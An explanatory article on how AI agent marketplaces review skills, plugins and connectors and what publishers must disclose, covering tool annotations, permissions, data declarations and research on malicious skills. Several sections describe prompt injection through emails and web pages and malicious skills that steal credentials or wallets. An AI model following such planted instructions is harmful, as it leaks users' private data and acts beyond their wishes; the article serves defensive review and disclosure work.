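# Pre-release review and disclosure requirements for AI agent marketplaces

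## What agent marketplaces list and why they review it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as opening files, searching the web, running programs and sending messages. An agent marketplace is an online catalogue through which outside publishers distribute agents, or parts that extend an agent, to other people and companies. An agent build is whatever a publisher submits for listing. In pre-release review, the marketplace's operator examines a build before it goes live. A disclosure requirement requires the publisher to state beforehand what the build is for, what it can do or access, what data it uses and what side effects it has.

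Users can rarely do this checking themselves. Most cannot read code, and some agents run on the publisher's computers, where users cannot see the code. They rely on the publisher's description on the listing page and on whatever checks the marketplace operator made before allowing the listing.

### Skills, plugins, connectors and hosted agents

A skill is a package of written instructions that teaches an agent how to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, a published format for such packages, defines a skill as a folder with one required file, which holds a name, a description and the instructions in ordinary prose. The skill's author may add scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill when it starts, reads the full instructions once a task seems to call for them, and opens the remaining files only if it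 needs them. A reviewer therefore has to read files that the agent may open rarely or never. The format requires only the name and description, so a skill can comply without disclosing which files, accounts or network connections it uses.

An installed skill has the powers of the agent that reads it. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, describe skills as code with "access to your tools and your data". They warned that a malicious skill could leak sensitive information, run commands, send messages in the user's name, or download and run other programs. Security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted in a summary of a Permiso Security report by the security news site The Hacker News, compared skills with browser extensions. A browser partly confines its extensions, but an agent has every privilege its user has granted, so a bad skill may compromise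 every system for which the agent holds a password.

In Anthropic's directory for its Claude models, a plugin can bundle skills, a server program that runs on the user's computer, and references to servers elsewhere. Anthropic accepts skills only as part of a plugin. Plugins can change more of the software in some other systems. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its agent software, DeepSeek Harness, on the principle that everything is a plugin, and according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), a third-party plugin can replace even the built-in functions.

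A connector links an agent to a service that the publisher runs, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. A tool is a single operation, such as sending an email or searching a calendar. The user typically signs in to the service, and the agent receives a list of tools and calls them as needed. The publisher's code stays on the publisher's server, and the connector can reach the accounts the user has linked and any data the agent puts in its requests. The agent reads each reply from the service before deciding on its next step.

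The publisher of a hosted agent runs the model and controls its instructions and tools. The customer submits a task, often with access to company records or accounts, and receives the result. The agent can reach whatever the customer has given it access to, and whatever else the publisher has connected out of the customer's view.

### What a reviewer can and cannot see

Skills and plugins are packages, fixed sets of files that the publisher hands over. A reviewer can read every line and attach the verdict to exactly those files. Anthropic checks a plugin at one commit, a saved snapshot of the publisher's folder, and scans again when the publisher changes something. ClawHub, the catalogue for OpenClaw, similarly creates a version record for each publication that cannot change afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*.

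Connectors and hosted agents are remote services, so the reviewer gets much less to examine. For a connector, the publisher submits little more than an address, a list of tools with their descriptions and input formats, and some guidance for testing. The reviewer can call the tools and read the replies, but can't see the code that produces them or any copy of the data that the publisher keeps. The publisher can also replace that code at any time without changing the listing. Anthropic's checklist for connector publishers therefore focuses on how they split, name, label and describe their tools. Some connectors in Claude's directory carry a "verified" label, but Anthropic tells users that "Verification isn't a security audit".

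Even after reading a package in full, a reviewer can't be sure what it will do. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the building blocks of agents and rates tools as verifiable before use, but skills as only partly so. The rating for tools is based on the schema, the formal description of what a tool accepts and returns. Software can check a schema in advance, but it doesn't specify what the server does with the data it receives. A reviewer can read all of a skill's text, but the skill's effect depends on how a language model interprets that text in the middle of a task the reviewer has never seen.

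Many builds also combine packaged files with remote content. A plugin may refer to a remote server, and if the publisher runs that server, Anthropic asks them to submit it separately as a connector. A skill may tell the agent to fetch further instructions from an outside address while it works. The security company Snyk includes this pattern in its risk categories as an unverifiable dependency. A reviewer who reads the whole package for such a skill still sees only part of what the agent will read.

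### Why written instructions can be as dangerous as code

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent follows instructions its user never gave. It works because the user's request, web pages, emails and tool replies all reach the language model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from content it should only read. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer, since a web page that the user asks the agent to summarise can carry the instructions. The Hacker News described an attack of this kind on OpenClaw.

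A malicious skill has an even easier path, because the user has deliberately installed its instructions and the agent treats them as guidance. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, noted that such a skill can use the agent's own files, command line and stored credentials without exploiting a conventional software flaw. Antivirus programs recognise known malware by its signature, an identifying pattern. OpenClaw acknowledged that, in its own scanning, a skill that tells the agent in plain language to do harm "won't trigger a virus signature". Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, and its human reviewers confirmed malicious content in the written instructions of 76.

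### The main marketplaces

The marketplaces differ most in how much stands between a publisher and the public. From open publishing to gated listing, the main ones are these:

- ClawHub lists skills and plugins for OpenClaw and is open to publishing, subject to upload checks, automated scans, user reports and moderators.
- The ChatGPT directory lists connectors under the name of apps, and OpenAI reviews each one before publication; it began to take submissions on 17 December 2025, the date of OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).
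- Claude's directory takes plugins and connectors from anyone on a paid plan, and by default a reviewer at Anthropic publishes each plugin version that has passed the automated checks.
- Google Cloud Marketplace offers agents from Google's commercial partners to business customers, next to other cloud software, after a review by Google.
- Salesforce AgentExchange offers agents and agent components to companies that use Salesforce's business software, and its partners go through a security review.

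Operators in China are building their own catalogues. In early November 2026, DeepSeek was still planning its official plugin store, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) and, three days later, Chang's *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands* (2026). TechNode reported that about 35,000 plugins already existed, and roughly 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. For community plugins, DeepSeek sends users to a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. 凤凰网 reported that DeepSeek has promised to improve plugin security along with the store.

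Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, launched its DeepSkill platform in October with more than 370,000 skills, according to 吴 (2026) in *美团推出 DeepSkill AI Agent 技能平台，已收录超 37 万验证技能工具*. The platform scans the content of each skill and publishes a report on its capabilities and risks, on the principle that uploaders' descriptions should not be trusted. 吴's account closely follows the company's own presentation and does not report how often descriptions and content disagreed.

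### ClawHub in early 2026

Review became pressing in the first weeks of 2026, when OpenClaw and its catalogue were growing quickly. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to what appeared to be a single campaign.

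The publishers presented 111 of the listings as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, and others as stock-price trackers, Google Workspace helpers or automatic updaters. Users of the main campaign's skills ended up with software that steals data. Koi identified the version on Apple computers as Atomic Stealer, a known product that takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, personal files, keys that give access to other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Two further skills gave an outsider full control of the user's computer. Another, listed as a weather tool, sent out the file where the agent stores its credentials.

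On 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, Koi raised its count of malicious ones to 824. That was more than double its earlier count, but the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Other companies' figures differed. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of malicious skills. The antivirus company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. Snyk confirmed 76 cases, about 2% of its sample.

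These numbers are hard to compare because the companies looked at different sets of skills at different times and counted different things. The companies also sell protection against the problem they were measuring, and Koi released a scanning tool with its findings. A count of listings also does not measure how many people lost anything. Even so, several teams found many malicious skills within days of each other, and OpenClaw's maintainers did not dispute that they had a problem.

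Some of the danger was unintentional. The Hacker News reported an analysis in which 283 of 3,984 ClawHub skills, about 7%, had flaws that exposed users' credentials in readable form. If a well-meaning publisher doesn't know about such a flaw, even an honest declaration will omit it.

OpenClaw first let signed-in users report suspicious skills, and in February it began scanning every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal's help. Its maintainers warned that scanning was no "silver bullet", and malicious skills remained a problem through the year, on ClawHub and elsewhere. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported that a harmful skill had passed three security scans on another catalogue,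 skills.sh, and was still available there. Koi concluded that a new marketplace needs security tools early, because manual review cannot keep up once a catalogue holds a few thousand skills.

Any review, manual or automated, has to establish what the publisher says the build does, what it actually does, and who is responsible if the two differ, as with the skill listed as a weather tool that turned out to have been collecting passwords. In the ClawHub cases, users had little more to go on than a name and a professional-looking description. The operator can check what a package does by inspecting its files, but has to infer a remote service's behaviour from outside. OpenClaw now asks publishers for accurate metadata, partly so that its scans can detect mismatches between declared and observed behaviour.

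## What publishers must declare before listing

Marketplaces rarely collect a publisher's whole declaration in one place. A publisher who offers a connector in the ChatGPT directory writes the listing text, links to a privacy policy and labels each tool on the connector's own server. On ClawHub, most of the declaration is a few lines at the top of the skill's main file. Between them, the operators ask what a submission is for, which tools it offers, what those tools change, which permissions it needs, what data it collects, which outside services it contacts and what its limits are.

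A publisher's declaration helps a reviewer only if the reviewer could discover that it is wrong. A reviewer could disprove "Never deletes a message" by finding one deleted message, but almost any behaviour would fit "Manages your email", so that declaration is nearly useless.

### Purpose

A good statement of purpose explains what task the build performs, who it is for and when to use it. Anthropic requires publishers to describe narrowly and unambiguously what each tool or capability does and when the agent should call it. The description must precisely match the actual function, with no unexpected functions and no promises of features that don't exist. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also bar listings from comparing the build with other products or making unverifiable claims.

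A build's description should say when to use it, because the agent chooses among installed builds by their descriptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined 138,133 public skill files and found that 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use the skill. They classed 13.5% of descriptions as non-functional. In a keyword search test on 20,000 skills, the right skill came first for 88.5% of queries when its description was free of such defects, and for 82.6% when it was not. Most agents don't choose by keyword matching, so the gap is only a rough guide.

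Publishers have an incentive to describe a build clearly. For connectors, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that correcting common faults in tool descriptions could give a server a competitive advantage. The same incentive can tempt publishers to claim too much. OpenAI bars descriptions meant to make the model choose one build over another, or that encourage use well beyond what the user asked for.

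A reviewer can compare each tool and file with the stated purpose and ask why it is needed. For example, a weather tool does not need a file of passwords. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that no mechanism verifies that a skill's instructions stay within its description, so the skill format leaves this comparison to people or separate software. For connectors, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers to claim only functions they have already built and to maintain the description together with the code.

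### Tools

The tool list should have one entry for each thing the agent can do. OpenAI requires publishers to expose every operation as a separate tool with its own description, input format and annotations. It forbids general-purpose tools that would let the agent perform operations the publisher never listed for review.

Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both read and write requests. Its example is a tool that takes the type of request as a setting, so it can either fetch a record or delete it. Explaining the difference in the description isn't enough. The publisher has to split the tool, ideally into separate tools for reading, creating, updating and deleting. Otherwise, no single label could be accurate, and a user who wanted to allow reading would have to allow deletion as well.

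According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the submission portal for connectors connects to the publisher's server and imports the tool names, descriptions, input and output formats, and annotations. The reviewer therefore starts from the same list that the server gives to agents, rather than one the publisher typed in.

### Side effects and tool annotations

A side effect is a change a tool leaves behind, such as a sent message, an overwritten file or a cancelled booking. OpenAI does not allow hidden side effects, and it asks publishers to indicate when repeating a call may repeat its effect. Publishers declare basic facts about side effects in tool annotations, which are true-or-false labels in the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI requires an explicit value for three of these annotations on every tool.

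| Annotation | Protocol's assumption if blank | When OpenAI wants "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | False | The tool only retrieves, calculates or previews. Saving something, starting a job or sending a message makes it false. |
| Destructive | True | The tool may delete, overwrite, cancel, revoke access, or send or pay irreversibly. The possibility of undoing an action is not enough to make it false. |
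| Open-world | True | The tool deals with public or open-ended parties, as in web search. A tool confined to one private account may use false. |

The protocol's fourth annotation, idempotent, tells the agent's software whether it can safely repeat a call with the same inputs.

Anthropic asks publishers to give each tool a title and to label it read-only if it only reads data, or destructive if it modifies or deletes data. OpenAI defines destructive differently. Adding a line to a note is destructive under Anthropic's definition because it modifies data, but OpenAI treats purely additive changes as non-destructive. OpenAI counts sending an email as destructive because it can't be undone, while Anthropic's short definition doesn't mention sending. A publisher who follows both definitions may therefore have to label the same tool differently in the two directories.

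OpenAI used to require publishers to justify their annotations as well as declare them. *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that the submission form required these explanations, and in July 2026 OpenAI still required a written justification for each of the three values on every tool. The current guidelines state, "Annotation justifications are no longer required," though publishers must still provide the values. The page on remote servers still explains what a justification should contain, but the words "no longer" show that the guidelines are the later rule.

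Dropping the justifications saves publishers a good deal of writing but gives reviewers less to check. For a destructive tool, OpenAI wanted the publisher to explain what was irreversible, under what conditions, and which safeguards applied. A reviewer could test each of those statements, whereas a bare "true" commits the publisher to very little. The explanation never overrode the label, however. If the server labelled a tool as not read-only, the publisher had to correct the label on the server, and could not just call the tool "functionally read-only" on the form.

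Reviewers can check annotations by calling the tool on a test account and comparing the account before and after. OpenAI lists mismatches between a tool's annotations and its behaviour among its common reasons for rejection. Some publishers misunderstand what OpenAI wants. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a rejected publisher asked whether the rule on explicit values also covered the fourth annotation, which OpenAI's reference listed as optional.

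Many publishers leave out annotations when nobody requires them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the protocol's official registry, an open list without the directories' review. Of the 195 servers that started, 194 offered at least one tool. Publishers had annotated every tool on 72 of these servers and none on the other 122, leaving 58.8% of all tools without a label. A missing label therefore probably reflects a choice about the whole server and gives little information about the individual tool.

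Existing labels may not be informative either. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, recorded the annotations of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the same registry. They found at least one annotation on 74% of tools, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in all four fields on every one, mostly from a template. Among other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no annotations. A "destructive" label has no meaning on a tool also marked read-only, and only 3.1% of all tools had a meaningful one.

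### Why annotations block nothing

An annotation is text that the publisher's server sends to the client, the software in which the user runs the agent. The client may use it to decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) call every annotation a hint and say that clients must not trust hints from untrusted servers. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When the maintainers were first considering annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable".

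OpenAI tells publishers that annotations "do not grant permission" and do not replace access checks or human confirmation of irreversible actions. In Claude, a read-only label can let a tool run without confirmation each time, and a destructive label can trigger a confirmation. According to Anthropic, the outcome also depends on user, organisation and conversation settings.

Most other clients ignore the destructive label. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to tools. In 39 of them, a destructive label changed nothing by default. Seven of these asked the user before ordinary calls regardless of the label, and 32 had no approval step. Of the other two, OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI used the annotations to decide whether to ask for approval, and one left that decision to a language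 model.

Labels could protect users better if applications acted on them. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in their sample and found that 60.7% of the pairs enforced no human approval. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for confirmation unless the label said the tool was safe. The remaining pairs involved destructive tools that their publishers had labelled as harmless. Wrongly labelling a destructive tool as safe therefore does more damage once applications rely on labels, because they no longer ask for the confirmation that would have protected the user.

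A correctly labeled tool can still be dangerous, because its risk depends on what else the agent can use. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers give the example of a tool that searches emails, which on its own only reads data. If the same agent also reads text from strangers and can send data out, instructions planted in that text could lead it to find private messages and pass them on. The maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing for a firm guarantee that data cannot leave.

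### Permissions

The declaration of permissions should name every file, account, credential and program the build needs, with a reason for each. It should say "none" where none is needed, because a reviewer can't tell an intentional blank from an oversight. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, 63 of which leave the field for required tools blank, and warns that a blank doesn't mean the skill needs no tools.

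For connectors, permissions are usually scopes, which are named portions of access that the user grants when signing in. OpenAI requires publishers to tell users about every permission requested and to request only what the build needs. HubSpot, which runs a marketplace for its sales and marketing software, ties scopes to individual tools. For example, an app with a tool that takes in data about sales deals must request the scope for reading deals. A reviewer can compare the scopes with the tool list and ask about any that no tool needs. The service that holds the data can also enforce scopes by refusing requests that go beyond them.

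Skills have nothing comparable in their common format. An author can list tools in an optional field called "allowed-tools", which lets the agent use them without asking. Despite the field's name, every other tool can remain available. Whether the listed tools are approved in advance also depends on the software. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code applies the field, but its Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't read it.

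In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how authors use the field. They collected 6,309 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skillsmp, and could read the declarations of 6,061. Only 770 of these listed any tools, and 59% of those listed fewer capabilities than the skill's files contained. The researchers used a language model to read the files, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes. ClawHub's authors used the field about twice as often as skillsmp's, but 88% of their declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

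Earlier researchers had found the opposite problem on phones and in browsers, where developers requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app cannot use a permission it hasn't requested, so a cautious developer requests too many. A skill can use whatever the agent can use, so its author loses nothing by listing too few permissions in the field. The field also has no way to declare access to credentials.

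Under OpenClaw's *Skill format*, an author publishing on ClawHub uses a skill's metadata to declare its main credential, the environment variables it needs (settings on the user's computer that often hold passwords or access keys), the programs it requires, the configuration files it reads and any software it has to install. If the code refers to the access key for a task-list service and the metadata doesn't list that key, ClawHub's analysis flags a mismatch. The fields mostly describe what a skill needs in order to run, and none of them covers the files it changes or the addresses to which it sends data.

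*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a broader declaration, a manifest for skills modelled on Android's, in which each app declares its permissions before it runs. The manifest uses a fixed vocabulary of permissions, each with a protection level. Creating a new process on the computer, for example, counts as dangerous. The proposal also includes controls that apply while the skill runs, which would give skill authors a reason to declare every permission they need.

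### Data collected and outside services

A data declaration should state what data the publisher receives, why, who else gets it and when the publisher deletes it. OpenAI requires a published privacy policy that covers the categories of personal data, the purposes, the categories of recipients, the retention periods and any user controls. It also bans collecting some data, including passwords and health records. Anthropic requires a privacy policy for software that collects user data or connects to a remote service, and forbids such software from collecting unnecessary conversation data, even for logging.

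A reviewer can check what data a tool requests and returns, but has to trust the publisher about how long it keeps that data. A currency converter, for example, has no good reason to request the user's full conversation history. HubSpot applies the same reasoning to its own tools, so one that creates a price quote should not ask for a contact's meeting history. OpenAI rejects builds that return types of user data that the privacy policy doesn't list. It tells publishers to run realistic requests and list every user-related field in the replies, including those in debugging information.

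The declaration should name each outside service that receives data and specify what it receives. NVIDIA publishes skill cards, short documents that explain a skill to people deciding whether to use it. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* gives "The skill uses APIs" as an example of a weak statement. In the stronger version, the skill sends package names to OSV.dev to look up vulnerabilities and should not transmit source code or secrets. A reviewer can check that version against the skill's network traffic.

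Anthropic requires publishers to verify that they own or control the addresses their software connects to, except for plugins that use connectors already approved in the directory. If the agent can compose its own requests to another service, the tool's description must name that service or link to its documentation. A connector's publisher could still forward the data from its own server, where reviewers cannot see it, and even an accurate open-world annotation would not identify the recipient.

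Publishers on Google Cloud Marketplace describe each agent in an Agent Card, a machine-readable file. The card lists the agent's capabilities (called skills), its authentication methods, the addresses where other software can reach it, and a description of each scope, such as permission to retrieve the user's email address (Walia and Dantas, 2026, *A developer's guide to publishing agents in Gemini Enterprise*). Publishers must validate the card and complete reviews of the product details, pricing and technical integration before they can submit the agent for final testing, according to Google Cloud's *Publish your AI agent*.

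The card is a working part of the product as well as a disclosure. Google's Gemini Enterprise app uses it to display the agent, send it messages and sign users in. If the publisher gives a wrong address, the agent doesn't work, so the mistake is found quickly. Leaving a capability off the card causes no such failure. The fields Walia and Dantas describe also don't cover retention periods or irreversible effects, so a reviewer has to find those elsewhere.

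### Known limits

Known limits are the conditions under which a build fails or does unintended damage. OpenAI wants each tool's description to include relevant limitations. Publishers seldom volunteer them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 7% of 1,856 connector tools had descriptions with any security guidance.

NVIDIA's skill card lists a skill's owner, licence, intended use, place of use, dependencies, output and version, with references to supporting evidence such as a scan report. A separate section on limits pairs each risk with a measure to reduce it. NVIDIA considers "The skill could make mistakes" too vague, and suggests saying instead that the skill may generate incorrect repair steps and that users must review the proposed code before running it. For a skill that writes files, the stronger statement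 is that it may overwrite reports in one folder and will not write anywhere else. A reviewer can test whether it writes elsewhere by looking for changes outside the folder.

NVIDIA considers a card finished when someone who has not seen the code can tell what the skill is for, who is responsible for it, what it produces, what could go wrong and what evidence supports its release. This is a good test of readability, but a card containing false information could pass it. The template also accepts "Not Specified" when asking whether the skill needs a credential, so a publisher can complete the form without answering one of its most important questions.

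### A vague and a precise declaration

A hypothetical publisher offers an email assistant as a connector. Its first declaration reads: "An AI assistant that helps you manage your inbox. It may access your email data and work with trusted partners to give you the best experience." Nothing a reviewer could observe would contradict this, because managing an inbox could include deleting half of it, "email data" could mean one message or ten years of them, and the declaration doesn't name the partners.

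The second version makes claims that can fail:

| Field | Precise declaration | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds and summarises messages in one mailbox, drafts replies, and sends a draft when the user asks | A function that serves none of these tasks, such as compiling a marketing list |
| Tools | Search messages; read a message; save a new draft; send a draft | A fifth operation, or a search tool that can also send |
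| Side effects | Searching and reading change nothing. Saving adds a draft. Sending is irreversible, but a repeated call does not send the draft twice. | A message marked as read after a search, or a duplicate email |
| Permissions | Reading mail, creating drafts and sending; no access to contacts, calendar or mailbox settings | A sign-in page that requests access to contacts |
| Data collected | The publisher receives the search terms, the messages the tools retrieve and the text of drafts, and deletes them within 24 hours. It keeps the account name and time of each request for 30 days. | Message text on the publisher's server two days later |
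| Outside services | The mail provider and one named company whose model writes the summaries | Message text reaching anyone else |
| Known limits | Does not open attachments. Summaries may leave out important points. Messages may contain planted instructions that the agent follows. | A summary that includes text from an attachment |

For OpenAI, the publisher would label searching and reading email as read-only, non-destructive and not open-world. It would give saving a new draft the same labels, except that saving is not read-only. It would label sending as destructive and open-world, because sending can't be undone and the email can go to anyone.

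The labels for reading email are correct under OpenAI's rules, which allow "false" for open-world when a tool stays inside one private account. But any stranger can send email to that account, and emails are a common place to plant instructions for an agent. The open-world label therefore doesn't cover one of the assistant's main risks, and the publisher has to list that risk under known limits.

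A reviewer with a test mailbox could check most of the table in an afternoon. The promises on retention and outside recipients are harder to check because the evidence is on the publisher's server. They are still worth having, because a later leak of month-old messages would contradict the precise declaration but not the vague one.

### Free text and fixed categories

Fixed categories require publishers to give a definite answer, and software can compare those answers across thousands of builds. HubSpot sorts every agent tool into one of three types, according to whether it retrieves information, generates content or takes an action in the customer database. It also recommends a description of 50 to 150 characters. If a tool listed as retrieving information changes a record, its type is wrong, however the description is worded.

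OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* asks for a category from a set list and allows up to 20 capability labels in the publisher's own words. In its sample listing for a notes plugin, the labels are "Search notes" and "Read notes". If the same plugin could also delete notes, the publisher could omit that and still have labels in the right format. If a fixed list included a question about deletion, a publisher who hid that capability would at least have to give a false answer.

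Fixed categories are coarse. The destructive label applies equally to sending one email and to erasing a database. Trofimov and Novikov point out that even a full set of annotations doesn't specify how the agent's software can reverse an action or check whether an interrupted one took effect. More categories would help, but each one adds work for publishers and is useful only if someone acts on it. In March 2026 the protocol's maintainers were considering five proposals for new annotations or related features. For any proposal, they first asked what a client would do differently because of it.

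Free text can express conditions, such as "overwrites the report only if one with the same name exists". Unlike a tick-box, it can also contain dangerous instructions to the agent that reads it. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that tell Claude to call software the user didn't request, interfere with other tools, or fetch instructions from outside sources. It also rejects hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions, a ban its directory policy extends to skills. OpenAI likewise bans descriptions that seek secrets, conceal behaviour or override the platform's safeguards, whether in plain words or in code. Reviewers therefore have to check what each description claims about the tool and whether it could also act as a command to the agent.

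Declarations work best when they combine fixed answers for the facts that software acts on with a sentence or two for the conditions. OpenAI used both while it required justifications. A reasonable compromise would be to bring justifications back only for tools labelled destructive, because there are few of them and their explanations are the most informative.

### What long forms cost small publishers

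Most publishers are small. The median publisher among the 2,392 in Pandey and colleagues' sample had one skill, so the time spent on a form usually covers only one product. Connectors need more paperwork than skills. The median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census had 11 tools, so OpenAI would require 33 annotation values for it. The earlier rule would also have required 33 written justifications.

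Besides annotations, OpenAI requires a connector to have web pages for the product, support, privacy and terms of service, as well as a video, release notes and test material. Builds that contain only skills are exempt from most of these requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI listed more than a hundred errors in a submission, many of them about details such as file paths and the contrast of a brand colour against white. An operator who wants a shorter form could remove requirements like these first without losing any information about risk.

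A publisher who wants to be in several directories has to make separate declarations for each. OpenAI warns developers that listings and approvals from Claude's marketplace don't transfer. Operators also define terms such as "destructive" differently, so the publisher can't safely copy answers from one directory to another. Larger companies can assign the work to an employee, but someone who maintains a free connector in the evenings may settle for one directory or publish somewhere that doesn't require declarations.

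Automation reduces the work of making these declarations. OpenAI imports tool details from the server and can fill in much of the listing from a file in the package. NVIDIA offers a generator for skill cards and states that software can produce every required field, with a person verifying the result. Automation suits facts that are visible in the files, such as dependencies and output formats, but is less suited to a retention period, which is a promise by the publisher and may not appear in the code.

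A declaration that a program generates from the code will tend to match the code, whether or not the publisher knows what the build does. Users still get a better description, but a reviewer who later compares the two learns little about the publisher's honesty unless the publisher has first answered the most important questions in their own words, such as what the build can delete and where it sends data.

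## Which capabilities count as dangerous and what follows from declaring one

A capability is dangerous if it could seriously harm the user or other people, whatever the publisher intends. The definition leaves out intent because a reviewer can usually work out what a build can access, but can only guess why the publisher wanted that access. An honest publisher may therefore have to declare a dangerous capability, and the operator then has to decide how to respond.

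Having a powerful capability is a poor test of danger on its own, because most skills have one. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the 6,309 skills they studied could run commands on the user's computer, about a third could read files, and 13% could access credentials. Seven in ten had at least one capability they classed as elevated, but at least 1,250 of those skills scored zero on their exposure scale, which measures how much damage a skill's capabilities could do.

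Combinations of capabilities are more informative than single ones. In the same sample, 397 skills could both reach credentials and send data over a network. By another count, 628 combined private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, which together allow instructions planted in the text to leak the data. The researchers found only that these routes existed, not that anyone had used them.

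The main classes of dangerous capability differ in who is likely to get hurt:

| Class | Examples | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the computer | Running commands, installing software | The user |
| Private data with a way out | Reading passwords and contacting an outside address | The user, and people whose data the user holds |
| Irreversible actions | Deleting records, publishing, paying | The user, and anyone who relies on the records |
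| Tools for use against others | Breaking into accounts, covert tracking, impersonation | Third parties |
| Serious decisions about people | Medical assessment, insurance, hiring | The person whose case it is |

### Malice, carelessness and power

A reviewer who finds a dangerous capability may be dealing with a thief, a careless programmer or a competent publisher whose product needs it. These cases call for different responses, but reviews often fail to distinguish them.

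Researchers who study malicious skills define them narrowly. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), for example, includes only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers confirmed, and excludes negligent flaws. Such flaws are far more common than confirmed malice. *SkillTester* (2026) reports that a Snyk audit confirmed 76 malicious skills, while 1,467 skills had at least one security flaw and 534 had a critical one.

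Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe a skill for controlling a Roku television that a trusted OpenClaw maintainer published carelessly. It did what it promised, but it also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram and other programs on the computer, without clear access control or adequate disclosure. It needed repair and a better declaration. By contrast, the publisher of a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files had nothing to correct. That skill openly used the user's existing login, and ClawHub rated it clean even though a scanner gave it a risk score of 100.

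Pandey and colleagues measured malice and power separately on the same skills. In July and August 2026, a language model read every file in each skill, and an agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox. A different model assessed the records of most runs. Each finding counted towards either a threat score, for malicious intent, or an exposure score, for power, but not both. The researchers did not choose which skills to run by how suspicious they looked, so they also ran apparently harmless ones.

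| Level of exposure | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious | Benign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 98% |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 85% |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 75% |

Every skill with a suspicious or malicious verdict had at least medium exposure. But about four in five of the skills with high or critical exposure (1,306 of 1,621) were benign, so a reviewer who checked only whether the publisher was hostile would have passed those 1,306.

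Malicious skills mislabeled as benign are unlikely to explain this. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats, which suggests that they had misjudged at most about 2.1% of the benign group, or around 125 skills. Even if all of those had high or critical exposure, nearly 1,200 benign skills would remain at those levels.

The number of malicious skills is less certain. The researchers had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand and gave no false-positive rate. When they rescanned 89 skills, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time. Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner. The sample left out the most and least popular skills, so the shares don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

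The threat score also reflects more than hostility. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat contained offensive security tools, which professionals might use to test a client's network and criminals to break into it. The publishers of these tools may not have hidden anything.

### Skills made for harming others

A build can do exactly what its listing promises and still be dangerous if the person who installs it wants to harm someone else. *HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, studies skills of this kind. It combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies into 21 categories. Fourteen cover prohibited uses, such as fraud, cyber attacks and privacy violations. The other seven cover high-risk uses, such as medical advice and hiring, which the paper counts as harmful only if the skill neither calls for human review nor discloses the use of AI.

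A language model scored 98,440 skills from ClawHub and another catalogue, Skills.Rest, by their names, descriptions and section headings. It classed 4,858 (4.93%) as harmful. The figure is approximate because, in a sample of 500 skills that two people labelled, about a quarter of those the model would have flagged were not harmful.

About a third of the 4,858 skills fell into the high-risk categories. One was a professionally written tool that predicted whether intensive-care patients would survive but didn't require a clinician to check the result. The publisher could correct that fault with a few lines of text, but no added safeguard would make a skill for defrauding people acceptable.

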